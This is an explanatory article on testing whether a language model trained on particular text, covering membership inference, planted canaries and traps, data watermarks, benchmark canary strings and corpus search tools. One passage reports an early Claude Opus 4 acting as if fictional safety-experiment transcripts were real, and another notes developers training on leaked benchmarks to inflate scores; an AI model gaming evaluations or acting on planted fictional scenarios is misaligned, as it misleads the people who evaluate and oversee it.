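Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference cannot give reliable evidence against a closed production model. They are right about the error rate, and better scores would not change that. But they do not address how large the signal is, or how often a test would be wrong if the model could be retrained, as an open model can be.

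### A model and its twin

The Allen Institute for AI has released the data for its Olmo 2 models and enough of the training code to reconstruct the order of that data in training. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the midtraining of the smallest of these models, which has about a billion parameters. They kept this stage of 50 billion tokens the same as in the original run, except that they substituted their own documents at about 0.2% of the positions.

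The researchers chose 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in each pair matched in source, length and how predictable the model found the text beforehand, and a coin flip decided which one went into training. Because the institute had published its own version of the same run, the researchers also had practically the same model trained without the documents. They call this model the twin, and Zhang and colleagues say an accuser never has one.

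For each document they measured how much its log-probability differed between the two models, and then compared the partners:

gain(document) = average log p per token in the new model − average log p per token in the twin

effect = average over pairs of [gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)]

The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once. Banaei and colleagues had searched the whole corpus to check that it had no overlap of 40 words or more with these documents. The effect was 0.0221, meaning that one appearance made each token about 2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, which is more than chance could plausibly produce.

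The same effect is almost useless for telling whether a single document was used in training. The difference within a pair had an average of 0.022 and a standard deviation of 0.031, which means many unused documents gained more than many used ones. With the twin as the reference model, the reference ratio had an AUC of 0.767 and detected 3.8% of the inserted documents at a 1% false-positive rate.

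Suppose an owner checks 1,000 files with that test, of which 100 really were in the corpus. The test correctly flags about 4 of the 100. It also flags 1% of the other 900, which is 9. So only about 30% of the flagged files were used in training:

3.8 / (3.8 + 9) ≈ 0.30

If one file in 500 had been in the corpus, the figure would be under 1%.

Standardising each document's ratio, by dividing it by its own estimated error, raises the share caught from 3.8% to 8.8%, because long documents give steadier averages than short ones. Another refinement sets a separate threshold for each kind of text, because unused arXiv papers happened to score high and had pushed up the common threshold for everything else. With separate thresholds, the plain ratio catches 16.5% and the standardised one 31.4%. At 31.4%, about 78% of the flags in the example above would be correct. Most of the benefit is for short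 texts, though. With separate thresholds, the plain ratio caught 52% of StackExchange posts but 5.5% of full arXiv papers, which are closer to a 60-page manual. The researchers added both refinements after fixing their original plan, so these figures deserve somewhat less confidence than the 3.8%.

All of them also depend on the twin. The next table shows how the plain ratio, with one threshold for all texts, performs when the tester has only a worse substitute. "Pairs needed" is the number of matched pairs a test on the whole collection needs to detect real use 80% of the time, with a 5% false positive rate.

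| Reference model | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| A run on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The model as it was before midtraining | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (loss only) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not reported |

The last column is the encouraging part. Variation between documents averages out when the tester combines many of them, and the arithmetic is simple. For these error rates, the number of pairs is roughly

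n ≈ (2.49 / d)²

where d is the average difference within a pair divided by its standard deviation. With the twin, d is 0.71 and n is 13. So evidence that can't convict one document can identify a collection of a dozen or so, provided that somebody matched the documents this carefully and flipped a coin.

Repetition quickly strengthens the signal. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers up to 32 times, and the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 6% of these papers after one copy, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. These percentages are rough because each level had only about 100 pairs, so one or two unused papers determined each threshold. Still, an owner whose document is on eight websites is in a much better position to show that a model trained on it than one whose document leaked once.

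When a document appears in training matters less than one would expect. Documents added early had a strong effect at first but lost at least 79% of it by the end of the stage. Documents added late had a weak effect at first, because training makes smaller adjustments as it proceeds, but kept most of it. Early and late documents therefore had similar effects by the end of the stage. This might not hold under another training schedule.

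The traces also largely survived when the researchers turned both models into assistants using the institute's full post-training, with 89% of the average effect remaining. The AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, and the share caught at a 1% false positive rate was 4.7%. A developer therefore could not expect ordinary post-training to hide what data it had used.

The file format could affect the result. In a side experiment, the researchers trained a model on the LaTeX source of scientific papers and then scored the text of the PDFs. Only about 35% of the effect carried over. Tarn has a PDF of its manual but doesn't know how the developer's software would have extracted the text, so it might be measuring the wrong string of tokens.

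These results come from one small model and one stage of its training, and don't cover the 4 trillion tokens of pretraining that came before. Larger models memorise more, so detection could work better on them. But the inserted documents were easier to detect than most because they began exactly where the model's input window began, and an accuser will not have a twin model for comparison.

### How many copies does it take?

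A second way to get accurate labels is to count how often each sentence occurs in the training data. The corpora of Olmo 2 and Pythia are public, and searchable indexes give exact counts. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used these counts to find out how many times a sentence must occur in a model's training data before its presence can be detected from the model's loss.

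The sentences were 10 to 16 words long and came from the middle of six old novels, including *Moby-Dick* and *Dracula*. Most of the controls were the same sentences with one word swapped for a near-synonym, such as "cottage" for "house", after a search confirmed that the altered version was not in the corpus. On these, the loss of the smallest Olmo 2 model gave an AUC of 0.60. Having more copies in the corpus did not help, as sentences with 1 to 9 copies scored 0.66 and those with 100 to 999 scored 0.57. The only strong result, 0.83, came from a dozen very famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies each, and with so few lines the true figure could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.98.

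Even that result has two possible explanations, because famous lines are copied often but may also be easy to predict for other reasons. To separate the two, Nik Khah compared how well models from both families predicted the same sentence. A sentence from *Moby-Dick* might occur a hundred times in Olmo 2's corpus and ten times in Pythia's. If exposure matters, the Olmo 2 model should predict it better. Because the sentence is the same for both models, the effects of its style and difficulty largely cancel out. Nik Khah made the comparison within each novel, in case one family is better at predicting Melville in general.

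Exposure mattered only slightly. Across 747 sentences, the correlation between extra copies and loss was −0.08 for models of about 7 billion parameters and −0.07 for models of about 13 billion, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The result for the larger models could well be due to chance. Extra copies explained less than 1% of the variation in loss. The method cannot measure the effect of exposure on the famous lines, because they are common in both corpora.

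The study also revealed a flaw in its own controls. An original sentence had a lower loss than its one-word edit in over 90% of pairs, but the gap was about the same whether the original occurred once or a hundred times. The original word fit the sentence better than the substitute. Comparing a document with lightly altered versions of itself will therefore give the same result for a text the model has never seen. If Tarn replaced "41" with other numbers and "bonnet" with "cover", for instance, the original might have a lower loss because engineers say "bonnet".

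The choice of controls also affected the results for the famous lines, which gave an AUC of 0.83 against one-word edits and 0.94 against plain modern sentences written for the study.

Nik Khah needed about a thousand copies to see a strong signal, while Banaei and colleagues could detect most papers after four to eight. The main difference is that Banaei and colleagues had the twin as a close reference model. Without one, their results were near chance too. A Pythia model is a poor reference for Olmo 2 because it was trained on a different corpus and splits text into different tokens. The texts also differed greatly in length. A sentence of a dozen words has few tokens to average over, whereas the papers had thousands. When Banaei and colleagues scored only the first 16 tokens of each paper, the AUC was 0.587 even with the twin, against 0.726 for the first 4,096. The one-word edits may also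 have hidden some of the signal, because a model that has learned a sentence will also assign a higher probability to a version that differs by one word.

Larger models may behave differently. Nik Khah found that the gap between originals and edits grew with the number of copies in the 13-billion-parameter model, but not in the smaller ones. This finding depends heavily on the twelve famous lines, and Nik Khah calls it the weakest point in the study's argument.

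### When only a near-copy was in the corpus

If a model was trained on a near-copy of the disputed text, a test based on its word probabilities can wrongly identify the disputed text as training data. Near-copies are common in news because agencies sell the same story to hundreds of papers, each of which changes a sentence or two.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often near-copies cause false flags in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They picked 200 news stories with naturally occurring near-copies and fine-tuned 128 versions of a Pythia model, randomly varying which stories were included. They calibrated their test for each story using scores from models that had seen no version of it, setting the threshold to flag 1% of such cases. When a story was absent but its near-copies were present, the test flagged it 99.7% of the time. This problem did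 not occur for stories without near-copies. A cruder test, which used one threshold for every story, flagged 61% of the absent stories whose near-copies were present.

For an archive in which a share π of the unused files have near-copies in the corpus, the real false-positive rate is

(1 − π) × rate without near-copies + π × rate with near-copies

If one unused file in ten has a near-copy, a test that its maker advertises at 1% would wrongly flag about 11%.

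Removing duplicates from the corpus did not solve this, because developers usually delete only documents that overlap heavily. The looser copies that survived such a filter still produced false flags more than 90% of the time. Paraphrases that shared almost no wording with the original raised the false-flag rate only from a nominal 5% to 10%.

Fine-tuning on a small collection leaves a far stronger trace of a document than a single appearance among trillions of tokens, so the 99.7% figure is not a forecast for a commercial model's pretraining data. There, near-copies might leave as little trace as the document itself. But the problem with near-copies arises with any test strong enough to detect anything, and stronger tests make it worse.

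The test could detect almost perfectly whether *some* version of a story had been in training, with an AUC of 0.98. When a near-copy had been in training, the test was less reliable at detecting whether the exact story had been there too, with an AUC of 0.75. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend that testers report whether some version was present and decline to rule on whether the exact text was. That may be enough for a newspaper, since a lightly edited copy of its article still contains most of the original. It won't help Tarn's lawyers if they want to prove that the developer used the contractor's upload and not a distributor's copy.

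### Pooling a whole collection

Owners often have many documents, and the calculation with 13 pairs shows why they would want to combine them. This is called dataset inference. In the version Maini and colleagues proposed for language models, the owner provides a suspect set of texts that the developer may have used and a validation set of comparable texts that nobody outside could have seen.

The tester splits the suspect and validation sets in half and computes 52 membership scores for every text in the first halves, including the loss, Min-K%, reference ratios and many variants. Because no single score works on every kind of writing, a linear regression then finds the combination that best separates suspect texts from validation texts. The tester applies this combination to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data on average than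 the validation texts do. The null hypothesis is that the suspect set was not used for training. The tester repeats the procedure with ten random splits and combines the results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on one lucky split.

On the largest Pythia model, with 1,000 texts each from the training data and the unused data, the method correctly identified the training data in all 20 sections of the Pile. When the researchers compared unused texts with other unused texts, it gave no false positives. Their cutoff of p < 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, but many of the p-values were below 10^-30. For more than half of the sections, about 100 texts were enough.

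Those results depend on how the developers of the Pile divided it. They set aside validation texts from the same sources as the training texts, so the two sets differed only in whether they were used for training. The regression picks up any difference between the sets. If the validation texts are rougher, newer or on other subjects, that difference will produce a false sign of training. Splitting the sets in half doesn't prevent this, because both halves have the same fault.

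More data makes this worse. Pooling averages out random variation between documents, but a systematic difference stays the same size while the uncertainty around it shrinks, so a large enough collection will produce a tiny p-value from a trivial mismatch. Most of the text that Banaei and colleagues inserted came from arXiv, so the model got better at arXiv papers generally. Papers they had not inserted gained 0.042 per token, which is more than the effect of being inserted. When they compared 13 of these unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test classified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. Similarly, a developer that had trained on thousands of other valve manuals would appear to have trained on Tarn's, even if it hadn't.

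Pooling is valid when nothing except the developer's use could have made the suspect set different from the validation set. Random assignment guarantees that the sets were alike to begin with. Without it, the owner has to argue that they were, and suitable texts for a validation set may not exist, for example because the author has died. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) notes that the source of the original data may no longer be available to supply more.

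Suppose Tarn has 26 manuals by the same technical writers, and it sent 13 to distributors and kept the rest in a safe. If it released the manuals for its best-selling valves, the comparison would be unfair, because people write more about popular valves online. Choosing the 13 at random would make it fair. A positive result would then show that the released manuals, or text derived from them, had reached the corpus, though it wouldn't rule out near-copies. Thirteen pairs would be enough only with a nearly perfect reference model. With an earlier checkpoint as the reference, which Olmo 2's developers publish but most commercial developers don't, Tarn would need about 87 pairs.

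Tarn did not randomise anything before its contractor left. An owner who has not yet released a document can still add a random string to it, and later check how the model ranks that string against others the owner might have drawn.

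## What can a marker planted in advance prove?

Mapmakers have long added fake streets and towns to their maps, and dictionary editors have added fake entries, so that anyone who copied their work would copy the fakes too. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to AI. A fake street in a rival's map reveals the copying, but a language model combines what it learns from a vast number of pages and may never output the fake text. An owner who marks a document therefore needs a way to detect the mark in a model that doesn't reproduce it.

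### The canary test

The method comes from privacy research. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, wanted to let developers check whether a model had memorised secrets from its training data, such as a card number. They proposed planting a canary, a random string whose later appearance in the model shows that the model learned from that data. In one experiment they added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. They then computed the probability the model assigned to the sentence with each possible nine-digit number. Of the billion versions, the real one was the most probable, about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

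Ranking first doesn't mean that the model would output the number. The model gave 0 the highest probability as the first digit, so greedy decoding would have got that digit wrong.

Carlini and colleagues turned the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the real one)

With a billion possible numbers, exposure ranges from 0 for the lowest-ranked number to about 29.9 for the highest-ranked. Each extra point halves the share of numbers that rank at least as high as the canary, so an exposure of 10 puts it in the top 1/1,024.

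"The Secret Sharer" also tested Smart Compose, the Google feature that suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Random phrases, called canaries, were inserted up to 10,000 times each among a billion training sequences. Very rare canaries left no measurable trace, and one inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. This was reassuring for Google, because nobody could have extracted a phrase with so low a score. But a data owner could treat the same score as evidence that the model had trained on the canary, because one it had never seen would rank that high only about once in a thousand times.

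### Why a random draw gives a guarantee

Zhang and colleagues, who argued that membership inference on ordinary text has an unknowable false-positive rate, show that a canary avoids the problem. Suppose an owner draws a marker at random from a set X of possible markers and publishes it. Later the owner ranks every member of X by the suspect model's loss, lowest first. If the developer did not train the model on the marker, then

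chance that the marker ranks in the top k ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possible markers.

Any model that had no contact with the marker still ranks the members of X in some order, perhaps favouring numbers with a lot of zeros. But the owner was equally likely to draw any member of X, and the draw had nothing to do with the model, so the chance that the marker is in the model's top k is k/|X|. Ties can make it slightly lower. Since this holds for each such model separately, it also holds on average over all the models that the developer might have trained, so the test doesn't require retraining.

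X may well contain a string to which half of all models would give a low loss by luck, but the guarantee still holds because the owner is unlikely to have drawn that string. Ordinary text has no such guarantee, since nobody drew it from a list.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that puts a random nine-digit identifier on each article. A model that wasn't trained on an article's identifier has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking it first among the billion possibilities. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the identifier only has to rank in the top ten million.

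Scoring a billion strings on a commercial model is hardly practical, so a tester would compare the marker with a random sample of the alternatives. Say Tarn Valve put a random number in its manual and now draws 9,999 other numbers in the same way. If the developer never used the manual, the real number is only another random draw, and each of the 10,000 is equally likely to get the best score. By the earlier formula for p, p is 1/10,000 if no alternative scores as well as the real number, and 38/10,000, or 0.38%, if 37 do.

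Testing many models weakens the evidence. An owner who tests 20 innocent models with a 1% threshold has an 18% chance of accusing at least one. With a 0.01% threshold, the chance is 0.2%.

### What the guarantee depends on

Tarn's engineers have to draw the number at random. If they choose one because it looks distinctive, other people may have chosen it for the same reason, and a model might assign it a higher probability than other numbers without having been trained on the manual.

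The marker must also have no effect on the rest of the corpus, so it can't be anything people would repeat online, such as a random name for a new valve. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest putting a meaningless string in a part of the web page's code that browsers don't display, where only a crawler is likely to read it. A lawsuit could break this condition, because models trained after a public court filing quotes the marker might have learned it from the filing.

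Finally, the owner needs to record the draw before publication. A company's documents contain many random-looking strings, such as order numbers and file names. If Tarn tested a thousand of these and presented the best one as its marker, that string would probably rank in about the top thousandth by luck alone. *SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) proposes depositing the markers under seal before releasing the documents. The sealed record should also fix the set of alternatives and the scoring method, because an owner who chose those afterwards could cherry-pick them too.

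When all this holds, a high rank is very good evidence for the first of Tarn's four claims, that text carrying the marker was in the corpus. It doesn't show which copy the developer used. Tarn could find that out by giving each distributor and contractor a copy with a different marker, although each marker would then appear in fewer places and be harder to detect.

### How many copies a marker needs

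The guarantee limits only false accusations. Whether the test detects real use depends on how well the model learned the marker, and researchers have measured this in very different settings. Meeus and colleagues repeated trap sentences inside single books. Wei, Wang and Jia (*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, 2024) attached the same random string to every document in a collection. Panda, Tang and colleagues (*Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, 2025) designed canaries to be as easy to memorise as possible. Weinberg proposes five kinds of hidden marker under the name SIGIL.

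| Marker | Model | Copies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap sentence, 100 tokens | 1.3 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 1,000 in one book | AUC 0.75 |
| Trap sentence, 100 tokens | Same | 100 in one book | AUC 0.64 |
| Random strings already in the corpus | 176 billion parameters, 366 billion tokens | About 90 | Dependable detection at a 5% false-positive rate |
| Canaries built to be memorised | 0.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned | About 1 | 49.6% caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
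| SIGIL | None (simulation) | 0.1% to 10% of documents marked | 33% to 78% caught at a 5% false-positive rate |

The trap sentences are the hardest test, because the model was small and its corpus enormous. Meeus and colleagues first tried two existing membership tests on whole books without traps, and the AUCs were 0.51 and 0.52, no better than guessing. They then put one trap in each of 7,500 out-of-copyright books. A 50-token trap repeated 100 times was still undetectable, with an AUC of 0.52. They reached 0.75 only with a 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times, which adds 100,000 tokens to the book, about the length of the average book in the study.

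An AUC of 0.75 is also too weak to prove that a model was trained on a particular book. Zhang and colleagues note that the trap study doesn't use a rank test or bound the false-positive rate. A rank test would be easy to add, because the traps were random output from another language model. An owner could generate thousands more by the same procedure and see where the real one ranks among them. Odd-sounding traps would work best, since the AUC rose from roughly 0.65 for the most predictable traps to 0.8 for the least predictable.

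Wei and colleagues compared their marker with random alternatives. In small models that they trained themselves, marking more than about 200 documents brought little benefit, because by then the model had learned the string about as well as it could. Longer strings gave a clearer result, because chance variation averages out over more characters. They also marked 256 documents with an 80-character string and gradually enlarged the corpus to 12 billion tokens. As the corpus grew, detection weakened in a model with 70 million parameters but hardly at all in one with 410 million.

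To test whether this would work at a realistic size, the researchers used BLOOM, an open model whose training data is mostly public. They looked for hashes, which are random-looking strings of letters and digits that software computes from a file. Some hashes recur in error messages and code, so they appeared many times in BLOOM's training data. The researchers compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings of the same length. This reliably detected hashes that occurred about 90 times or more. Some of the longest hashes, at 128 characters, were very clearly detectable after only 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed over 100. Two long hashes gave weak results despite many occurrences, which turned out to be repeats within the same document.

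Differences between the two studies help explain the gap between BLOOM's 90 copies and the trap study's 1,000. BLOOM has over a hundred times as many parameters and was trained on about an eighth as much text, so each copy had more effect. Random characters are also more surprising than sentences from a language model. The trap study put all the copies in one book, which may have weakened their effect, as it did for the two hashes. Today's largest models are closer in size to BLOOM than to the trap study's model, but they are trained on far more text than BLOOM was, so neither number applies directly to them.

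Training settings also affect how strongly a model memorises a marker. Carlini and colleagues trained two models to nearly the same accuracy with different settings. One memorised a canary so strongly that nine copies were enough to extract it, and the other memorised far less. A marker that ranks in the middle of its alternatives is therefore poor evidence that the developer didn't use the document.

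As the fourth row shows, Panda and colleagues could detect a marker after a single copy. They attached a one-token secret to an ordinary piece of text and fine-tuned models on data that contained it. On the model in the table, random secrets gave a detection rate of only 4.2%. Their most consistent design uses tokens that the model has never seen in any text, which only the developer can add to the vocabulary. An outside data owner could use very rare words instead, but would have to draw them at random from a list to keep the guarantee. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, rare tokens raised detection only from 41% to 49%. These figures come from fine-tuning on about 36 million tokens, far fewer than in pretraining, and results got worse when the researchers trained the models to predict the whole text, as pretraining does.

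The SIGIL figures come from a simulation, and Weinberg trained no models. The simulator drew scores for "trained" and "untrained" models from two bell curves, and a formula fitted to earlier studies set the distance between the curves. The detection rates follow from that formula, so they are not evidence that real models would memorise the markers. The same goes for the finding that detection survives complete paraphrasing.

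SIGIL also lacks the rank guarantee in its current form, because it uses a t-test to compare the markers with "matched controls" instead of with other strings that the owner might have drawn. One of its sample markers is a phrase about hashing and an invented "Weinberg transform". If the controls are slightly less plausible than this marker, a model trained on other cryptography text could assign the marker a higher probability without having been trained on it.

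Another approach changes the wording throughout a text instead of adding a string. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces selected words with less predictable synonyms. Zhang and colleagues describe a version for machine-written text, in which a secret random key splits the vocabulary into two lists and the model generating the text uses words from one list slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text starts to do the same. Detection can work when only 5% of the training text carries the mark, but no single owner supplies 5% of a corpus of trillions of tokens. The method is much more useful to a company that suspects a rival of fine-tuning on its chatbot's answers than it is to Tarn.

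### Testing a marker with plain questions

Most of these tests need the model's probabilities, but Tarn can only type prompts. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes a marker that can be tested with prompts alone. The marker is an invented fact written in ordinary prose, and the tester asks the finished chatbot about it.

This can carry the same guarantee if the planted facts are drawn at random. Suppose a future Tarn manual mentions a fictitious supplier of gaskets, and Tarn draws the supplier's home town from a list of 100. A chatbot that was not trained on the manual can pick a town from the list, but it will match the draw only 1% of the time. If Tarn plants three such facts, each drawn separately, the chance of that chatbot getting all three right is one in a million. Tarn would have to fix the questions in advance and allow one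 answer to each, since a tester who keeps asking will eventually get the right town by luck. Tarn should also switch off web search, or the chatbot may look the answer up. The facts also have to be ones that nobody will repeat or act on, which rules out many of the options in a service manual.

### Canary strings as labels

Benchmark designers use canary strings for a different purpose, which is to keep test material out of training data. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and its scores mean little if the model has already seen the answers. The BIG-bench team therefore put a unique string in the files of its 2022 collection of tasks and asked developers to exclude any document containing it from training data. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* recounts that other benchmarks and blog posts about AI evaluation later included the same string.

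The label works only if developers look for it. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), a survey, points out that it does nothing to stop a developer who wants to train on the benchmark to raise a model's scores. The label has also failed to keep its string out of well-known models. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can all reproduce it.

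A model without web access can't guess a long random canary string, so a correct recitation shows that some text containing the string was in its training data. It doesn't show that the model was trained on benchmark questions, because the string also appears on pages without any. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a blog post from November 2025, therefore goes too far in inferring from the string that Google probably trained on a broad range of benchmark data. Dave Orr of Google has confirmed that the company doesn't filter by canary string and uses other methods. A reply to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that Google looks for the text of the questions, whether or not the string is present. If that filter works, the resulting model could recite the string without having been trained on the questions.

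Conversely, a developer could delete the line with the string and train on everything below it. The model would then fail to recite the string even though it had been trained on every answer.

Recall of the tasks themselves is much better evidence of contamination. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test in which the raw version of GPT-4 recited the string and reproduced large portions of the code for several of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested.

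*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, puts the same string in its public files and in an unpublished set of questions. According to the paper, the private questions have leaked if a model recites the string but its developer never had access to the public files. But an outsider can rarely establish that a developer had no access to a public web page. Using a different string for each set would have shown directly whether the private questions had leaked.

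The benchmark also accepts near-matches, in case a model gets a character wrong. The first 22 of the string's 28 characters spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary", and only the last six look random. A model that got the first 22 right and all six of the rest wrong would still score 0.79 out of 1 for similarity, so a match is meaningful evidence only if the model reproduces the last six.

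Developers can also use labels to keep their own research out of later models. Anthropic reports in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that about 150,000 transcripts from one of its safety experiments had ended up in the model's pretraining data. The transcripts lacked the instructions that explained the fictional setting, and an early version of the model sometimes behaved as if the fiction were true. Anthropic now labels the transcripts it releases with canary strings.

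### How markers get lost

A marker has to survive the cleaning that developers do before training. They usually deduplicate whole documents, which does not remove a string that recurs in different documents. Some developers also remove repeated passages, which could reduce 90 copies of a marker to one. Meeus and colleagues expect removing repeated passages to remain uncommon, because it takes a lot of computation on a large corpus. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests varying each copy slightly so that no two are identical.

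Quality filters are less predictable. The trap sentences passed the filters that Meeus and colleagues considered, but those sentences were made of words, and a long run of random characters looks more like junk. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* finds that invented facts in normal prose survive filtering better. Filters can also make a marker more common in the training data. *Gaperon* (2025) calculates that if a filter keeps only the top 5% of documents, and a leaked benchmark page is among them, the page becomes about 20 times as common in what remains.

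Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it. However, software that later extracts the page's readable text may discard anything a visitor couldn't see, including hidden strings.

A developer who knows about a marker can remove it. Wei and colleagues tried marking text by replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. Readers don't notice the change, but it alters the tokens. Software that converts the characters back would erase the mark in one pass. Lookalike characters also become weaker markers when several owners use them, because the model learns to predict odd spellings in general, whereas random strings barely interfere with each other. If a developer has a model paraphrase web pages before training on them, a random string is unlikely to survive, although an invented fact might.

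Planted markers don't help with text that is already public. Tarn can mark the next edition of its manual, but a positive result would show only that the new edition had entered a training corpus.

Nobody planted the BLOOM hashes as markers, so Tarn could check whether its old manual also contains an unplanned marker. Its publishing software may have stamped a document number on every page. If the software generated that number at random and it appears nowhere else, Tarn could rank it against other numbers in the same format. The number would occur 60 times, though all in one document, and the test would still need the model's probabilities.

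## What does inspecting the training data settle?

If Tarn Valve could search the training corpus, it would not have to infer anything from the model's behaviour. The search might also show what website a page came from, which tests on the model can rarely do. Anyone can run such a search in seconds on a few open corpora, but searching the training data of the models behind commercial chatbots has so far required a lawsuit.

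### Searching an open corpus

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search tools first build an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses one called a suffix array. The software treats the text from each position in the corpus onwards as one long string, then sorts all these strings. Those that begin with "tighten the bonnet bolts" end up next to each other in the sorted list. To count them, the software finds the first and last by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 40 steps for 1.4 trillion tokens. An index of that size fills about 10 terabytes, and one large computer built it in two days. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase is.

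The count includes only exact matches, so it is a minimum. Nik Khah points out that the index won't count a copy with a curly quotation mark or a line break in a different place. The index he used for Olmo 2 also omits a short final stage of training, so it misses any copies there.

A count of zero needs checking, because a broken server or a badly formed query can also return zero. Nik Khah began every batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and rejected the batch if that returned zero. Long queries can also return too few matches. When he extended passages from old novels word by word, most kept their counts up to forty words, but some lost nine-tenths of their matches after the twenty-fifth word. A 140-word paragraph typically returned zero, although the books were certainly in the corpus.

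Tarn should therefore not paste in a whole page. It would do better to search for a dozen sentences of 10 to 16 words from different parts of the manual, and then open the matching documents to see whether the same one keeps turning up. That last step matters. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, measure how much of a benchmark question is in a corpus by cutting it into overlapping 50-character pieces:

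overlap = pieces found at least once / all pieces

Under one method, a question is "dirty" if at least 80% of its text matches text in the training data, and "clean" if less than 20% does. But the matching pieces can come from different documents, so a manual full of stock safety warnings could score highly without being in the training data.

Other tools tolerate small differences. *FindMyText* (Olsen, Lison and colleagues, 2026) converts every run of k words into a number and keeps only the smallest number in each sliding window of w runs. Two texts that share k + w − 1 consecutive words will therefore have at least one number in common. With k = 5 and w = 4, eight consecutive shared words are enough. The software then looks for shared numbers that appear in the same order and at roughly the same spacing in both texts, which distinguishes a copied passage from two documents that happen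 to use the same phrases.

In tests on Wikipedia, scientific papers and 171 million web pages, this method separated edited copies from rewritten texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. A standard tool for finding near-duplicates scored between 0.28 and 0.69. The test was deliberately hard because the rewritten texts stayed close in meaning to documents in the corpus. However, the copies shared about half a page with the corpus, while the rewritten texts shared no more than a sentence or two, which made them easier to tell apart. The result therefore doesn't show how the method handles a single copied paragraph.

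Olsen and colleagues do not try to detect heavy paraphrase or translation. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) goes a little further, finding phrases with similar words in a 1.4-trillion-token corpus, usually in under 0.3 seconds. Neither tool is built to detect the garbled copies from which small models learned a social media post in the earlier experiment. A search that finds nothing is good evidence that the corpus contained no ordinary copy, but it can't rule out every way the content might have got in.

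### Tracing an answer back to the corpus

An investigator can also search the training data for the words in a model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the Allen Institute for AI offers for doing this with its Olmo models. For Olmo 2 32B, the tool searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, including post-training data, in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

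The tool first finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and is not part of a longer match. It multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in tests of the tool, it would keep 23 stretches. The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch, merges overlapping results, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. For most pretraining documents, the user can see the address of the original web page.

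Suppose an Olmo model gave the figure of 41 newton-metres and the tool found the same sentence in a copy of Tarn's manual. The match would show that the sentence was in the corpus, but not that the manual caused the answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against reading matches as causes. In one of their examples, Olmo solves a competition problem and writes out the calculation that 10 choose 4 is 210. The same line occurs in its post-training data, but a model that had learned the formula elsewhere would write it too.

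The ranking doesn't help with this, because it measures whether a document is on the same topic. Some methods estimate a document's influence directly, but they take too much computation to use on trillions of tokens.

The tool can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. The new names broke the matching text into short fragments that many programs share, and the true source no longer ranked first. The same could happen if the model rewords Tarn's instruction. To show that the manual changed the answer, somebody would still need a comparable model trained without it.

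### What a public archive says about a private corpus

Commercial developers don't publish their corpora, but they draw on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone can search. The non-profit that runs it has collected pages since 2008. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) states that the company pretrained its models on a filtered version of Common Crawl and on new datasets it built from many other websites.

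If Tarn finds its manual in Common Crawl, it knows that the page was public and that a crawler reached it by a certain date, but the developer's filters may still have removed the page from the training data. If Tarn finds nothing, the developer may still have collected the page itself. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, note that Common Crawl holds only a fraction of the web, and that websites can treat its crawler differently from a developer's own. Among the million most visited sites, 10.6% blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. Some newspapers with licensing deals admit OpenAI's crawlers and refuse others. They add that if a website blocks OpenAI's training crawler but admits the one that fetches pages for ChatGPT users, the site's text may appear in those users' chats, and could enter the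 corpus if OpenAI trains on the chats.

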